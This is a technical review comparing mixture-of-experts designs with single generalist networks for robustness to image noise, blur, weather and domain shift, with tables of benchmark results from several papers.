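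At low levels of distortion the best weights were nearly equal, even though one of the experts specialises in clean pictures. The other two had also seen clean pictures in half of their training, so all three were competent, and they made somewhat different mistakes. Suppose that on three nearly clean pictures the experts give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with each expert giving each value once. Any single expert has an average loss of 0.61, while the equal blend gives 0.6 every time, for a loss of 0.51. At high distortion the best weights favoured the matching specialist. Suppose that the pictures are badly blurred, and that the blur expert gives the correct class 0.7 while the others give it 0.1. The blur expert alone has a loss of 0.36, and the equal blend has a loss of 1.20.

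Dodge and Karam tested each system at ten levels of each distortion and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A score of 1.00 would mean perfect accuracy at every level. They used two image collections of everyday objects (Caltech101 and Caltech256), one of indoor scenes (Scene67) and 50 ImageNet classes. The scores below are averages over noise and blur.

| System | Caltech101 | Caltech256 | Scene67 | ImageNet subset |
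|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the gate's weights | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hard choice of the top expert | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Plain average of the three experts | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Generalist | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The mixture scored highest on all four datasets. The plain average uses the same three experts without a gate, so its lower scores show that the gate helped, most of all on Scene67. There the average scored below the noise expert alone (0.33), which shows that averaging in two unsuited experts can be worse than always using one expert.

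The scores for each distortion are more informative about the two claims behind the design:

| Dataset | Noise: specialist | Noise: generalist | Blur: specialist | Blur: generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Caltech256 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Scene67 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The hard choice scored the same as the matching specialist, to two decimal places, in all eight comparisons. The gate therefore almost certainly picked the right expert whenever the pick affected the score, which is good evidence that the condition is easy to recognise.

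The evidence for conflicting features is more mixed. The noise expert was poor at blur, as expected. On Caltech256 it scored 0.19, slightly below the 0.20 of the clean expert, which was fine-tuned without blurred pictures. But the generalist, trained on both distortions, scored only 0.02 below the matching specialist on average over the eight comparisons, and on Caltech101 it was slightly better at noise. Some of this gap may come from the training mix, since each distortion appeared in a quarter of the generalist's training pictures, while each specialist's distortion appeared in half of its own. The full mixture beat the hard choice by a further 0.01 or 0.02, but that gain comes from blending experts, not from selecting the right one.

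Dodge and Karam tested only noise and blur, the same two distortions they had trained on, over the same range of levels. They chose this pair because noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them. This setup favours routing, because the experts conflict strongly and a gate can easily tell the conditions apart.

### Separate early layers, shared late layers

Dodge and Karam also tried to save memory by letting the experts share layers, and the position of the shared layers mattered a great deal.

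The existing TreeNet design shares the early layers and gives each expert its own late layers, on the reasoning that early layers learn similar things in most networks. Dodge and Karam also tried the reverse, which they call an Inverted-TreeNet. Each expert has its own early layers, which can adapt to its distortion. The gate's weights blend the experts' features into one set, and a single copy of the late layers uses it to produce an answer. To train the network, they froze the clean expert's late layers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the early layers for each distortion.

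| Arrangement | Parameters (millions) | Caltech101 | Caltech256 | Scene67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 405 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Separate early layers, last three shared | 164 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Shared early layers, last two separate | 170 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With the last three layers shared, the system had about 40% of the parameters of the full mixture and scored higher on all three datasets. It was about a fifth larger than a single VGG16. The version with shared early layers was about the same size and did much worse.

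Other work locates the effect of distortion in the early layers too. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, fine-tuned only the first few layers of several networks on blurred and noisy pictures. On two small datasets, adjusting the first three layers worked about as well as adjusting all the layers. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) corrected the average and spread of a network's features for each corruption, and found that this mattered more in the early layers than in the later ones. If blur mainly disrupts edges and textures, a specialist needs new edge and texture detectors but can keep the layers that combine their outputs to recognise an object such as a bus.

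Sharing saved memory, but it is less clear why it also improved the scores. Dodge and Karam suggest that frozen late layers cannot overfit the distorted pictures. This is plausible because the last three layers hold most of VGG16's parameters and the Caltech datasets supplied only 25 training pictures per class. But freezing might also have helped the generalist, whose late layers they did not freeze. The gap on Scene67 between the specialists' 0.47 and the generalist's 0.41 therefore combines the effects of specialisation and freezing, and the experiment has no comparison that separates them.

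Freezing may also help a single network. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet on ImageNet pictures with combined motion blur, defocus blur and noise. Its error on such pictures fell from 53.1% to 47.7%, while its error on clean ones stayed at 42.9%. The distortions were mild, with noise of at most 4 on the 255-point scale, so this is weak evidence about the severe levels at which specialists should be most useful.

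### More than two conditions

Dodge and Karam expected their method to extend easily to more distortions. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018), in *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested it on five: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, speckle noise, Gaussian blur and motion blur. On CIFAR-10, the mixture averaged 65.29% accuracy across these distortions and clean pictures, compared with 64.95% for a generalist trained on all five. The margins were 0.04 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.35 points on ImageNet. Hossain and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat both systems, so they had little reason to tune the mixture carefully or to favour the generalist.

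The overall margin on CIFAR-10 is small because larger differences on individual corruptions cancel out. The mixture was 3.7 points better on motion blur and 2.7 points better on Gaussian noise, but 5.8 points worse on speckle noise and 1.8 points worse on salt-and-pepper noise. A likely reason is that the three kinds of noise resemble one another. A generalist can apply what it learns from one kind to the others, while separate specialists cannot, and a gate has more trouble telling similar noises apart. If so, engineers should assign similar corruptions to a single expert and use separate experts for conditions that conflict.

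Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, combined conditions that are much less alike. Their system had to handle clean pictures, fog, snow and crafted perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. They trained nine experts on CIFAR-10: one for clean pictures, and two for each of four other conditions (simulated fog, simulated snow and two kinds of crafted perturbation), with one expert per strength. The gate and every expert were ResNet-18s, so the gate was far larger relative to its experts than Dodge and Karam's.

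MoRE uses soft routing. Xu, Wang and colleagues first trained the experts separately. They then froze all but the last layer of each expert and trained those last layers together with the gate, while attacking the whole system with crafted perturbations. They did this because an attacker who knows the system can target the gate as well as the experts, and a defence may fail as a whole even if each part looks strong when tested alone.

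They compared MoRE with two ways of training a single network on all the perturbations. One trains on whichever perturbation is currently worst for each picture, and the other minimises the average loss over all of them. The specialist column below gives results for the expert trained on that row's condition. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Matching specialist | MoRE | Single network, worst case | Single network, average |
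|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 | 83.1 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 88.4 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Snow | 82.7 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| Crafted, first kind | 48.0 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Crafted, second kind | 48.0 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

MoRE beat both single networks in every row, by at least 13 points on clean pictures. With nine experts and a gate, it also had about ten times as many parameters as either of them. The conflict between conditions is much clearer here than in Dodge and Karam's results, where the generalist was nearly as accurate as the specialists. Here, each single network scored more than 25 points below the clean expert on clean pictures.

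But MoRE fell 23 points short of the fog specialist on fog and 21 points short of the snow specialist on snow. Xu, Wang and colleagues say MoRE performs about as well as the individual experts on all types of perturbation, which is fair for the first kind of crafted perturbation but not for the weather. The fog specialist used to build MoRE classified 88.4% of the foggy pictures correctly, so a gate that recognised fog and relied on that specialist alone would have done the same.

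So the experts had the necessary skill, but the system failed to use it. The gate may often have failed to recognise fog. If it had sent every foggy picture either to the fog specialist or to the clean expert, which is 40.3% accurate on fog, a score of 65.2% would mean that it chose the specialist only about half the time. Or the gate may have recognised fog but still given too much weight to the other eight experts. The joint training may also have damaged the fog specialist's last layer while adapting it to attacks. The published results do not include the gate's weights or the retrained experts' separate scores, so they cannot show which of these happened.

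The attacks probably account for part of the gap. If an attacker can trick the gate into choosing the wrong expert, training against attacks should teach the gate to spread its weight across several experts. That would reduce accuracy on fog, where there is no attacker. A camera that only has to deal with weather might not need this protection. Even so, MoRE shows how far a system can fall below its own specialists when the gate has to handle many dissimilar conditions. Dodge and Karam's results, which covered only two distortions, gave no sign of this problem.

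### Specialists that start as a generalist

A more recent system for speaker verification adds a qualification about how to train the experts. Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

Gu, Zhao and Wei (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Robust Speaker Verification*, replaced one of the early stages of ResNet34, a standard network, with four parallel copies. Each copy is an expert for one kind of interference: babble (many people talking), music, reverberation or other noise. A classifier with three convolutional layers identifies the interference from the recording's frequency content. During training, all four experts run, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. In use, only the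 expert with the highest probability runs, so computation rises by only about 2%, although the network grows from 6.6 to 7.6 million parameters.

Training has two phases. For the first 75 of 150 passes through the data, all four experts receive identical updates, which amounts to training one generalist. In the second phase, each expert's updates depend on the classifier's weight for it, so the experts gradually specialise. The original loss still applies, which keeps them from diverging too far. The noise also gets louder during training, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 decibels, where the speech is far stronger than the noise, to about 0, where they are equally strong.

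The test recordings came from 40 speakers in the VoxCeleb1 collection. Gu and colleagues added noise at five levels from 0 to 20 decibels, and the equal error rates below are averages over these levels.

| Test condition | Single ResNet34 | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 1.98% | 1.91% |
| Babble | 4.30% | 3.96% |
| Music | 3.31% | 2.87% |
| Other noise | 3.94% | 3.23% |
| Noises from a collection not used in training | 4.92% | 3.59% |

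The experts helped in every condition and did not worsen performance on the original recordings. But with babble as loud as the speaker, two earlier systems without noise experts had lower error rates, 6.43% and 7.81% against 8.10%.

The largest improvement came on noises from the unused collection, for which the system had no dedicated expert. When Gu and colleagues tested separately trained experts one at a time, those for music and other noise also did well on these sounds, so the new noises may resemble the familiar ones. But the gain may also come mainly from something other than matching each recording to the right expert.

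Their other tests support the same conclusion. Across all four kinds of added noise, the average error rate was 4.12% for the single network and 3.41% for the full system. When they removed the loss that trains the classifier to identify the noise, the router had to learn from the speaker task alone. The error rate rose only to 3.60%, so the system kept nearly three quarters of its improvement without any noise labels. When they removed the shared first phase, the error rate rose to 6.80%, far worse than the single network. Gu and colleagues conclude that too much specialisation harms the features that identify a speaker, most of which are the same in any kind of noise.

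Lin and colleagues found something similar with their weather experts. They first trained one detector on all weathers, then copied it to make seven experts and trained those further. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 83.9% with this method and 74.9% when they trained the whole system directly. Snow and fog were rare in their data, and an expert trained only on snowy scenes has few cars to learn from. Dodge and Karam's specialists also began as copies of an already trained network. These results support a moderate version of the case for specialists, in which each is an adjusted copy of a shared model rather than a network trained from scratch on one condition.

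### Cheaper experts and conditions known in advance

A specialist can be very small if it only has to adjust a shared model. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) trains one expert per accent with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and stores each expert's changes to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, each expert stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so 60 experts take less memory than one more copy of the matrix. This largely removes the main disadvantage that Dodge and Karam saw in their design, which was memory use.

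*Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework* (2026) uses similar small experts to recognise the speech of children and adults from several sources. It has one expert for each source, a classifier as the router, and an additional mechanism for recordings whose source the classifier predicts with low confidence. In vision, *C2FXNet* (2026) blends experts for foggy, dark and clear scenes inside an object detector. The features of its baseline detector overlapped heavily across the three conditions, which suggests that a router using those features would have had difficulty distinguishing them. C2FXNet trains its own features to separate the conditions more clearly.

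Radio receivers suit this approach because noise level is a single quantity that affects every signal. A receiver may have to identify a signal's modulation, which is how the transmitter encoded data onto the wave. For this task, Gao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *MoE-AMC*, paired a convolutional network suited to clear signals with a transformer suited to noisy ones. Over noise levels from −20 to 30 decibels, the pair was 71.76% accurate, compared with 66.05% for the convolutional network alone and 52.30% for the transformer alone. The gate learned from the modulation labels without being given the noise level, so only the choice of the two experts reflected a known condition. They did not test a single network as large as the pair.

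*Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (Yu, Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes a system that estimates the signal-to-noise ratio and blends classifiers trained for different ranges of it, so a signal near the boundary between two ranges gets a mixture of both classifiers' answers. This avoids a weakness of hard routing, where a tiny change in the estimate can switch the expert. The system has half as many parameters as lightweight neural networks for the same task and needs 3% to 42% of their computation. Much of that saving must come from its decision trees and hand-designed features, which would need little computation with or without routing.

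Sometimes the condition is known before the input arrives. Telephone speech often covers a narrower band of frequencies than other speech, and a recogniser trained on narrowband speech tends to do poorly on wideband speech. *Beyond Hard Sharing* (2025) gives each bandwidth its own expert inside a shared speech model and selects between them by a fixed rule based on the recording's bandwidth label. There is no router to train, and a recording goes to the wrong expert only if its label is wrong. A vehicle maker who knows which of two cameras took a picture could likewise give each camera its own expert. Fog and motion blur come without such labels, so a system that handles them still depends on a router to choose the expert.

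## The case for one model trained on many conditions

A generalist has no router, so it cannot send a blurred picture to the wrong expert. How much that is worth depends on how far ahead the specialists are. For pictures in one condition, let *S* be the accuracy of the right specialist, *M* the accuracy of the wrong one and *G* the accuracy of the generalist. A router that picks the right specialist for a share *r* of the pictures beats the generalist only if

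$$r > \frac{G - M}{S - M}$$

On blurred pictures from Caltech256, Dodge and Karam's blur expert scored 0.40, their noise expert 0.19 and their generalist 0.35. If a router sent all its misrouted pictures to the noise expert, it would have to choose correctly more than 76% of the time to beat the generalist. On blurred pictures from Scene67, the blur expert and the generalist both scored 0.35, so even perfect routing would not have improved on the generalist.

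A generalist can also use all of its training pictures, whether they show fog, rain or sunshine, to learn features that stay the same across conditions, such as the wheels on a bus. Specialists copied from a generalist keep some of this advantage, but they require training a good generalist first. A generalist also takes less memory and computation than several experts of the same size. Because it needs no list of conditions, engineers can improve it with whatever varied data they can get.

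All this assumes that one network can learn many conditions at once. The case for a single model is much stronger if the training also helps with conditions nobody planned for, but the early evidence on this was discouraging.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Guessing at random would score about 6%. They used three kinds of training data:

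- a single distortion, such as blur, low contrast or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white
- half uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and half one other distortion
- every distortion except one type of noise

Each network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes did worse. The two types of noise look very similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Adding uniform noise to the training data seemed to help with a few other distortions, but those networks also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the improvement.

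The networks trained on all but one distortion reached high accuracy on the eight they had seen. They scored 11% to 14% on the type of noise left out of their training, while a specialist in that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, because nobody can train on an unlimited number of possible distortions.

One ordinary network learned eight conditions together, without a router. On noise not seen in training, this generalist did badly, and so did the specialist trained on the most similar noise. A router choosing among those specialists would have had no useful one to pick. The result is therefore at least as strong evidence against specialists as against generalists, although people often cite it against generalists.

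Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) replied in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that noise training does help with unseen corruptions if the amount of noise is right. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. They tried nine noise strengths, and the best was a standard deviation σ of about 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also tried drawing σ at random from several values for each image.

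The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column for the three noise types follows by arithmetic from the two columns beside it.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | All of ImageNet-C | Three noise types | Other twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Noise at σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 59 | 47.1 |
| Noise at five strengths, 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65 | 45.2 |

Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the fair test of generalisation is the last column, which covers blur, weather and digital corruptions that the fine-tuning never included. Accuracy there rose by 4.8 points. Noise training therefore helps with other corruptions too, but the gain on the noise types was more than six times as large.

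Rusak and colleagues then trained a second, small network to generate the noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, while training the classifier to withstand it. This raised accuracy on the twelve other types only slightly further, to 47.7%.

They attribute the difference from the 2018 results to the far more severe noise in the earlier experiments. Their own tests show that noise strength matters. But the earlier networks were also trained from scratch, and their uniform noise was added to greyscale pictures with contrast reduced to 30%, so severity may be only part of the explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues' results also contradict the idea that one type of noise never prepares a network for another. Training a ResNet-50 on speckle noise lowered its corruption error on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 83 to 55.

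### One noise level or many

The simplest specialist design uses one expert per noise level, since the conditions differ only in strength. In the table above, the model trained on five noise strengths did better on noise than the model trained on one, but worse on everything else. All five strengths were below 0.5, so these differences could come from mixing strengths, from using weaker noise, or both.

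*Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct comparison from a military application, though it uses simulated motion data instead of images. It trains networks to identify the tactic of a simulated swarm of attackers from their positions and velocities. The attackers either divide the targets among themselves or do not, and each one steers towards either its target's current position or its future position, which gives four tactics. Accuracy fell gradually as measurement noise increased, to 80% at a noise level of 50%.

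That study used 51 networks, each trained at one noise level from 0 to 50. *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025) then tested networks trained at a single level on all the other levels. The more noise a network had trained on, the better it did on very noisy data and the worse on cleaner data. This pattern makes specialists attractive, but one network trained on all 51 levels performed better at most of the noise levels tested.

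The 2025 paper calls the earlier 51 networks an ensemble, but doesn't make clear whether each handled only its own noise level, which would amount to perfect routing, or whether all 51 contributed to every answer. Its discussion of the noise results also doesn't separately assess how the combined network compares with that ensemble. The safest reading is that, at most but not all noise levels, one broadly trained network beat networks that were each trained on a single level.

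The combined network also had more training examples (146,880) than each single-level network (2,880). Its examples were noisy copies of the same simulated battles, so it did not see any new tactics or manoeuvres. Still, having 51 noisy copies of each battle makes memorisation harder. A fairer comparison would give each specialist 51 different noisy copies of each battle at its own noise level.

The same paper varied two other conditions, with similar results. A network trained with 1 to 15 defenders was more accurate at every number of defenders than networks trained with a fixed number. Another, trained on five patterns of defender movement, was over 90% accurate on four of them, while networks trained on a single pattern did poorly on dissimilar patterns. Both combined networks again had several times more training data.

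Noise levels are also an easy case for a generalist, because what a network learns at level 20 is useful at level 25, and a series of 50 time steps lets it smooth out random errors. Fog and sensor noise in photographs have much less in common than two levels of the same noise.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

If training on one corruption mostly helps with that corruption, another option is to train a network on images altered in so many ways that it cannot memorise any one alteration. Two methods from 2019 and 2020 became standard examples of this approach.

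Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, alter each training picture as follows:

1. Apply one to three simple operations in a row, chosen at random, such as rotating the picture slightly or reducing its number of colour levels. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original picture, again with a random weight, so that the outcome stays recognisable.
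4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

The network then learns to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions. If its lists of class probabilities for them are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, with average *m*, the added penalty is

$$JS = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} KL(p_i \,\|\, m)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a network can answer only "bus" or "truck". If it gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 for the original and for one altered version, but 0.3 for the other, the penalty is 0.19. If it gives 0.9 all three times, the penalty is zero. The penalty alone would be satisfied by a network that gave the same wrong answer every time, which is why the ordinary classification loss stays in place.

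On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4. Its image operations exclude noise, blur and changes of contrast or brightness to avoid training on the test corruptions. However, Rusak and colleagues point out that one operation, reducing the number of colour levels, produces images that resemble heavy JPEG compression, which is one of those corruptions.

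An ordinary network got 26.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. The variety from random chains of operations gave most of the improvement, reducing the error to 17.0%. Blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to create varied training images. It passes each image through a network that normally outputs an image much like its input, such as one built for image compression, while randomly damaging that network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with odd textures and colours that no simple formula would produce. The classifier trains on the originals and on distorted copies from two such networks. The choice of network seems to matter little, since a version with untrained, randomly generated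 networks also worked.

The next table compares these methods on ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column. The last three columns give the corruption error for single corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 51 | 80 | 66 |
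| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 64 | 65 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 49 | 76 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 46 | 61 | 54 |
| Crafted perturbations | 46.2 | 94.0 | 91 | 88 | 118 |

The baseline mCE here is 76.7 rather than 80.6 because the two papers started from differently trained versions of ResNet-50, so comparisons are safest within one paper.

### Clean accuracy and uneven gains

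The main objection to broad training is that a single network has to lose accuracy somewhere to gain robustness, either on clean pictures or on corruptions unlike those it trained on. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where training against crafted perturbations nearly doubled the error on clean pictures and made the network worse than AlexNet on fog.

MoRE, the nine-expert system, beat single networks that had to resist adversarial perturbations as well as fog and snow. Much of their poor performance may come from having to resist the adversarial perturbations. If so, it is little evidence of how a generalist would perform if it only had to cope with weather and a dirty lens.

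Training on ordinary corruptions lowers clean accuracy far less. Adding noise at σ = 0.5 to half of each batch lowered it by 0.2 points. AugMix and DeepAugment each made ResNet-50 slightly more accurate on clean pictures, though using both raised its clean error by 0.3 points. The effect depends on the task. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of shopfronts, DeepAugment raised the error on ordinary test pictures from 27.2% to 30.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 26.6%.

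The objection about uneven gains is stronger. Training on speckle noise did not help with fog or zoom blur. DeepAugment helped greatly with noise but only slightly with zoom blur. AugMix helped with noise and zoom blur but hardly at all with fog. Yin and colleagues' account of conflicting frequencies predicts some of this, in particular that training on noise will not help with fog.

But the usual response, training on more kinds of variety, has worked well so far. AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the error on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and combining them did better than either alone on nearly all of them, including fog and zoom blur. Robustness to noise and robustness to fog can't be strictly in conflict, because one ResNet-50 improved on both. Saikia and colleagues instead averaged two networks with different frequency biases.

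AugMix and DeepAugment show that a generalist trained only on clean pictures, or on one type of noise, is too weak a baseline for a routed system. But none of this evidence proves that a generalist matches a good specialist on the specialist's own condition. Both papers compare their methods with ordinary training, not with a set of specialists behind a router.

### Large pretrained models

A generalist can also get its variety from more training pictures, though in 2020 this was not clearly better than augmentation. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its mCE from 66.7 to 51.7. Using AugMix and DeepAugment instead lowered it to 44.5 with no additional labelled pictures. The pretrained version had a lower error on clean pictures, at 17.8% against 20.1%.

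Current models do much better. *DINOv3* reports a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C for its 7-billion-parameter model, which learned from unlabelled pictures. The classifier on top of it was trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If 19.6 is a plain error rate, the model gets about a fifth of the corrupted pictures wrong. If it is an mCE, which is measured relative to AlexNet's error of about 79%, the share is nearer 15%. Either way, corruption adds only 4 to 8 percentage points to the model's clean error of 11.6%, compared with 37 points for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the gap that motivated the early specialists has closed, at least on this test.

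Size alone does not explain the improvement; training data and method evidently matter too. In the same comparison, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scored 33.0, and Web-DINO, as large as DINOv3, scored 31.2. DINOv2, much smaller than any of these, scored 24.1. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that larger transformers were the most robust among models trained to match pictures with captions. But Saxena and colleagues found that parameter count did not determine the robustness of vision-language models, whose weaknesses varied from one family of corruptions to another.

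These models may score highly because they have seen similar corruptions before. Li and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between image features to compare two test sets with LAION, the web collection. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and LAION-C, their own set of artificial distortions, was about 70. Among nine models pretrained on LAION pictures, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older tests. Models that look equally robust on the older tests can therefore differ widely on unfamiliar distortions.

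Familiarity with common corruptions is useful to an engineer, because a car camera will meet blur and compression far more often than mosaics. But it weakens the claim that such a model will cope with a condition missing from its training data. Comparisons with people help to assess that claim. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found people more robust than standard networks on nearly every distortion. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reported that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on 17 sets of distorted pictures. On LAION-C, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. So at least some of the robustness extends beyond familiar corruptions.

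People and models still fail on different pictures. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests of 52 networks. Even the best network agreed with people about which pictures were hard only about half as well as people agreed with one another. An engineer therefore cannot safely predict which pictures a model will fail on by looking at them.

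Some ordinary corruptions also remain difficult. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by noise, blur and snow. Liu and colleagues judged six large models generally not robust, but they mainly compared each model's features before and after a picture was changed. Features can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so this finding is compatible with high accuracy on ImageNet-C. It matters more for tasks such as estimating depth, where a small change in the features may change the answer.

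A single model is not always smaller than a set of experts. DINOv3's largest model has about 17 times as many parameters as Dodge and Karam's three experts combined. In a data centre, one large network can supply features for several tasks, which spreads the computation across them, but a small camera has no room for it. The practical options for the camera are a small generalist or a few small experts, and a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment has an mCE of 53.6, compared with DINOv3's 19.6.

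## The case for experts that are not assigned to conditions in advance

A car maker can train experts for fog, rain and snow, but cracked lenses, low sun on wet roads and unforeseen faults will also affect its cameras' images. None of the prepared experts suits these problems, so in a third approach the designer provides several experts without assigning them to conditions, and the system learns how to divide the inputs among them.

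Dividing the work by named conditions may be a poor choice even when the designer knows all the conditions. Meta-Pi's router grouped speakers by gender rather than by individual, and Gu and colleagues' speaker verification system performed almost as well when its router learned without noise labels. A system that learns its own division might find a better one than its designer would. It can learn the division during training or, if it keeps learning, during use.

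### Experts for the parts of an object

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied domain generalisation in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*. This means training a model on several domains, or kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and testing it on a domain left out of training. Their model, GMoE, is a small vision transformer with sparse expert layers like those in V-MoE.

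They illustrate the idea with elephants. In ordinary photographs, grey wrinkled skin is almost enough to identify an elephant. A clip-art elephant may be pink, but it still has a trunk and large ears, so a network that recognises such parts should cope better when the style changes. Recognising parts involves conditional steps, such as "if this patch shows teeth, check whether they are curved". An expert layer suits these steps because the router can test the condition and each expert can carry out one branch.

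GMoE's router should therefore do almost the opposite of Dodge and Karam's gate. It should send an ear to the same expert whether the ear is in a photograph or a sketch. Li and colleagues expected this to be difficult for an ordinary router, since patches from two clip-art pictures often look more alike than an ear in clip art and an ear in a photograph. They used a router that compares only the direction of a patch's vector with a learned direction for each expert.

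GMoE starts from a pretrained transformer with 12 blocks and replaces the small network in each of two later blocks with six copies of that network. The router sends each patch to two of the six copies. The copies start out identical and become different as they train on different patches.

To see what the experts had learned, Li and colleagues redrew photographs of 200 bird species in three artistic styles and trained GMoE on them. The original photographs were labelled with the positions of 15 body parts. In the example pictures, one expert handled the beak, wings and tail, another the legs, and two the background. The same expert usually handled the same part in the photographs and in all three artistic styles. This division is tidier than what researchers have found in language models, but every picture in the collection shows a bird.

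### What the theorems prove

Li and colleagues support the design with two theorems, which extend an existing measure called algorithmic alignment. Suppose a task has *n* steps and a network has *n* parts, one for each step. If part *i* needs $M_i$ training examples to learn its step to a given accuracy, then

$$\text{Alignment} = n \cdot \max_i M_i$$

A lower value means that the network suits the task better.

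The first theorem is about two rules that both fit the training pictures. "Elephants have trunks" also holds for the test pictures, while "elephants are grey" does not. The network will be accurate on the test pictures if its alignment value for the trunk rule is no larger than the number of training examples, and wrong on them if this is true of the grey rule instead. A designer should therefore choose an architecture that makes the rule that holds for both sets of pictures easier to learn.

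The second theorem applies the measure to an expert layer with top-1 routing and a task made of if–then branches. With *N* experts and a router, the layer has *N* + 1 parts. Suppose the task has four branches, an expert needs 1,000 examples to learn one branch but 10,000 to learn all four, and the router needs fewer than 1,000. A single expert then gives a value of 2 × 10,000 = 20,000, four experts give 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, and eight give 9 × 1,000 = 9,000. Adding experts improves the value until each branch has its own expert, and then makes it worse.

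This shows that dividing the branches among experts would be efficient, but not that training will find that division. The underlying result also assumes that each part trains on correct answers for its own step, which Li and colleagues acknowledge real networks don't have.

Another assumption matters more for the claim that nobody can list the conditions of use. The designer doesn't have to name the conditions, but the training data must contain the features found in the test pictures. More exactly, no feature value may be more than *C* times as common in testing as in training, for some fixed *C*. If *C* is 10, an error that affects 0.1% of cases under the training distribution affects at most 1% under the test distribution. A feature that occurs in testing but never in training breaks the assumption. The theorem can therefore cover a sketch whose trunk and ears resemble those in the training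 paintings, but not a faulty sensor that produces patterns found in no training picture.

### GMoE against a plain transformer

Li and colleagues tested GMoE on DomainBed, a standard set of domain generalisation tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent on domains left out of training. Both transformers had matching ImageNet pretraining, and none of the three models used a special training method.

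| Dataset | What changes between domains | ResNet-50 | Plain transformer | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Artistic style | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | Artistic style | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of wildlife camera | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
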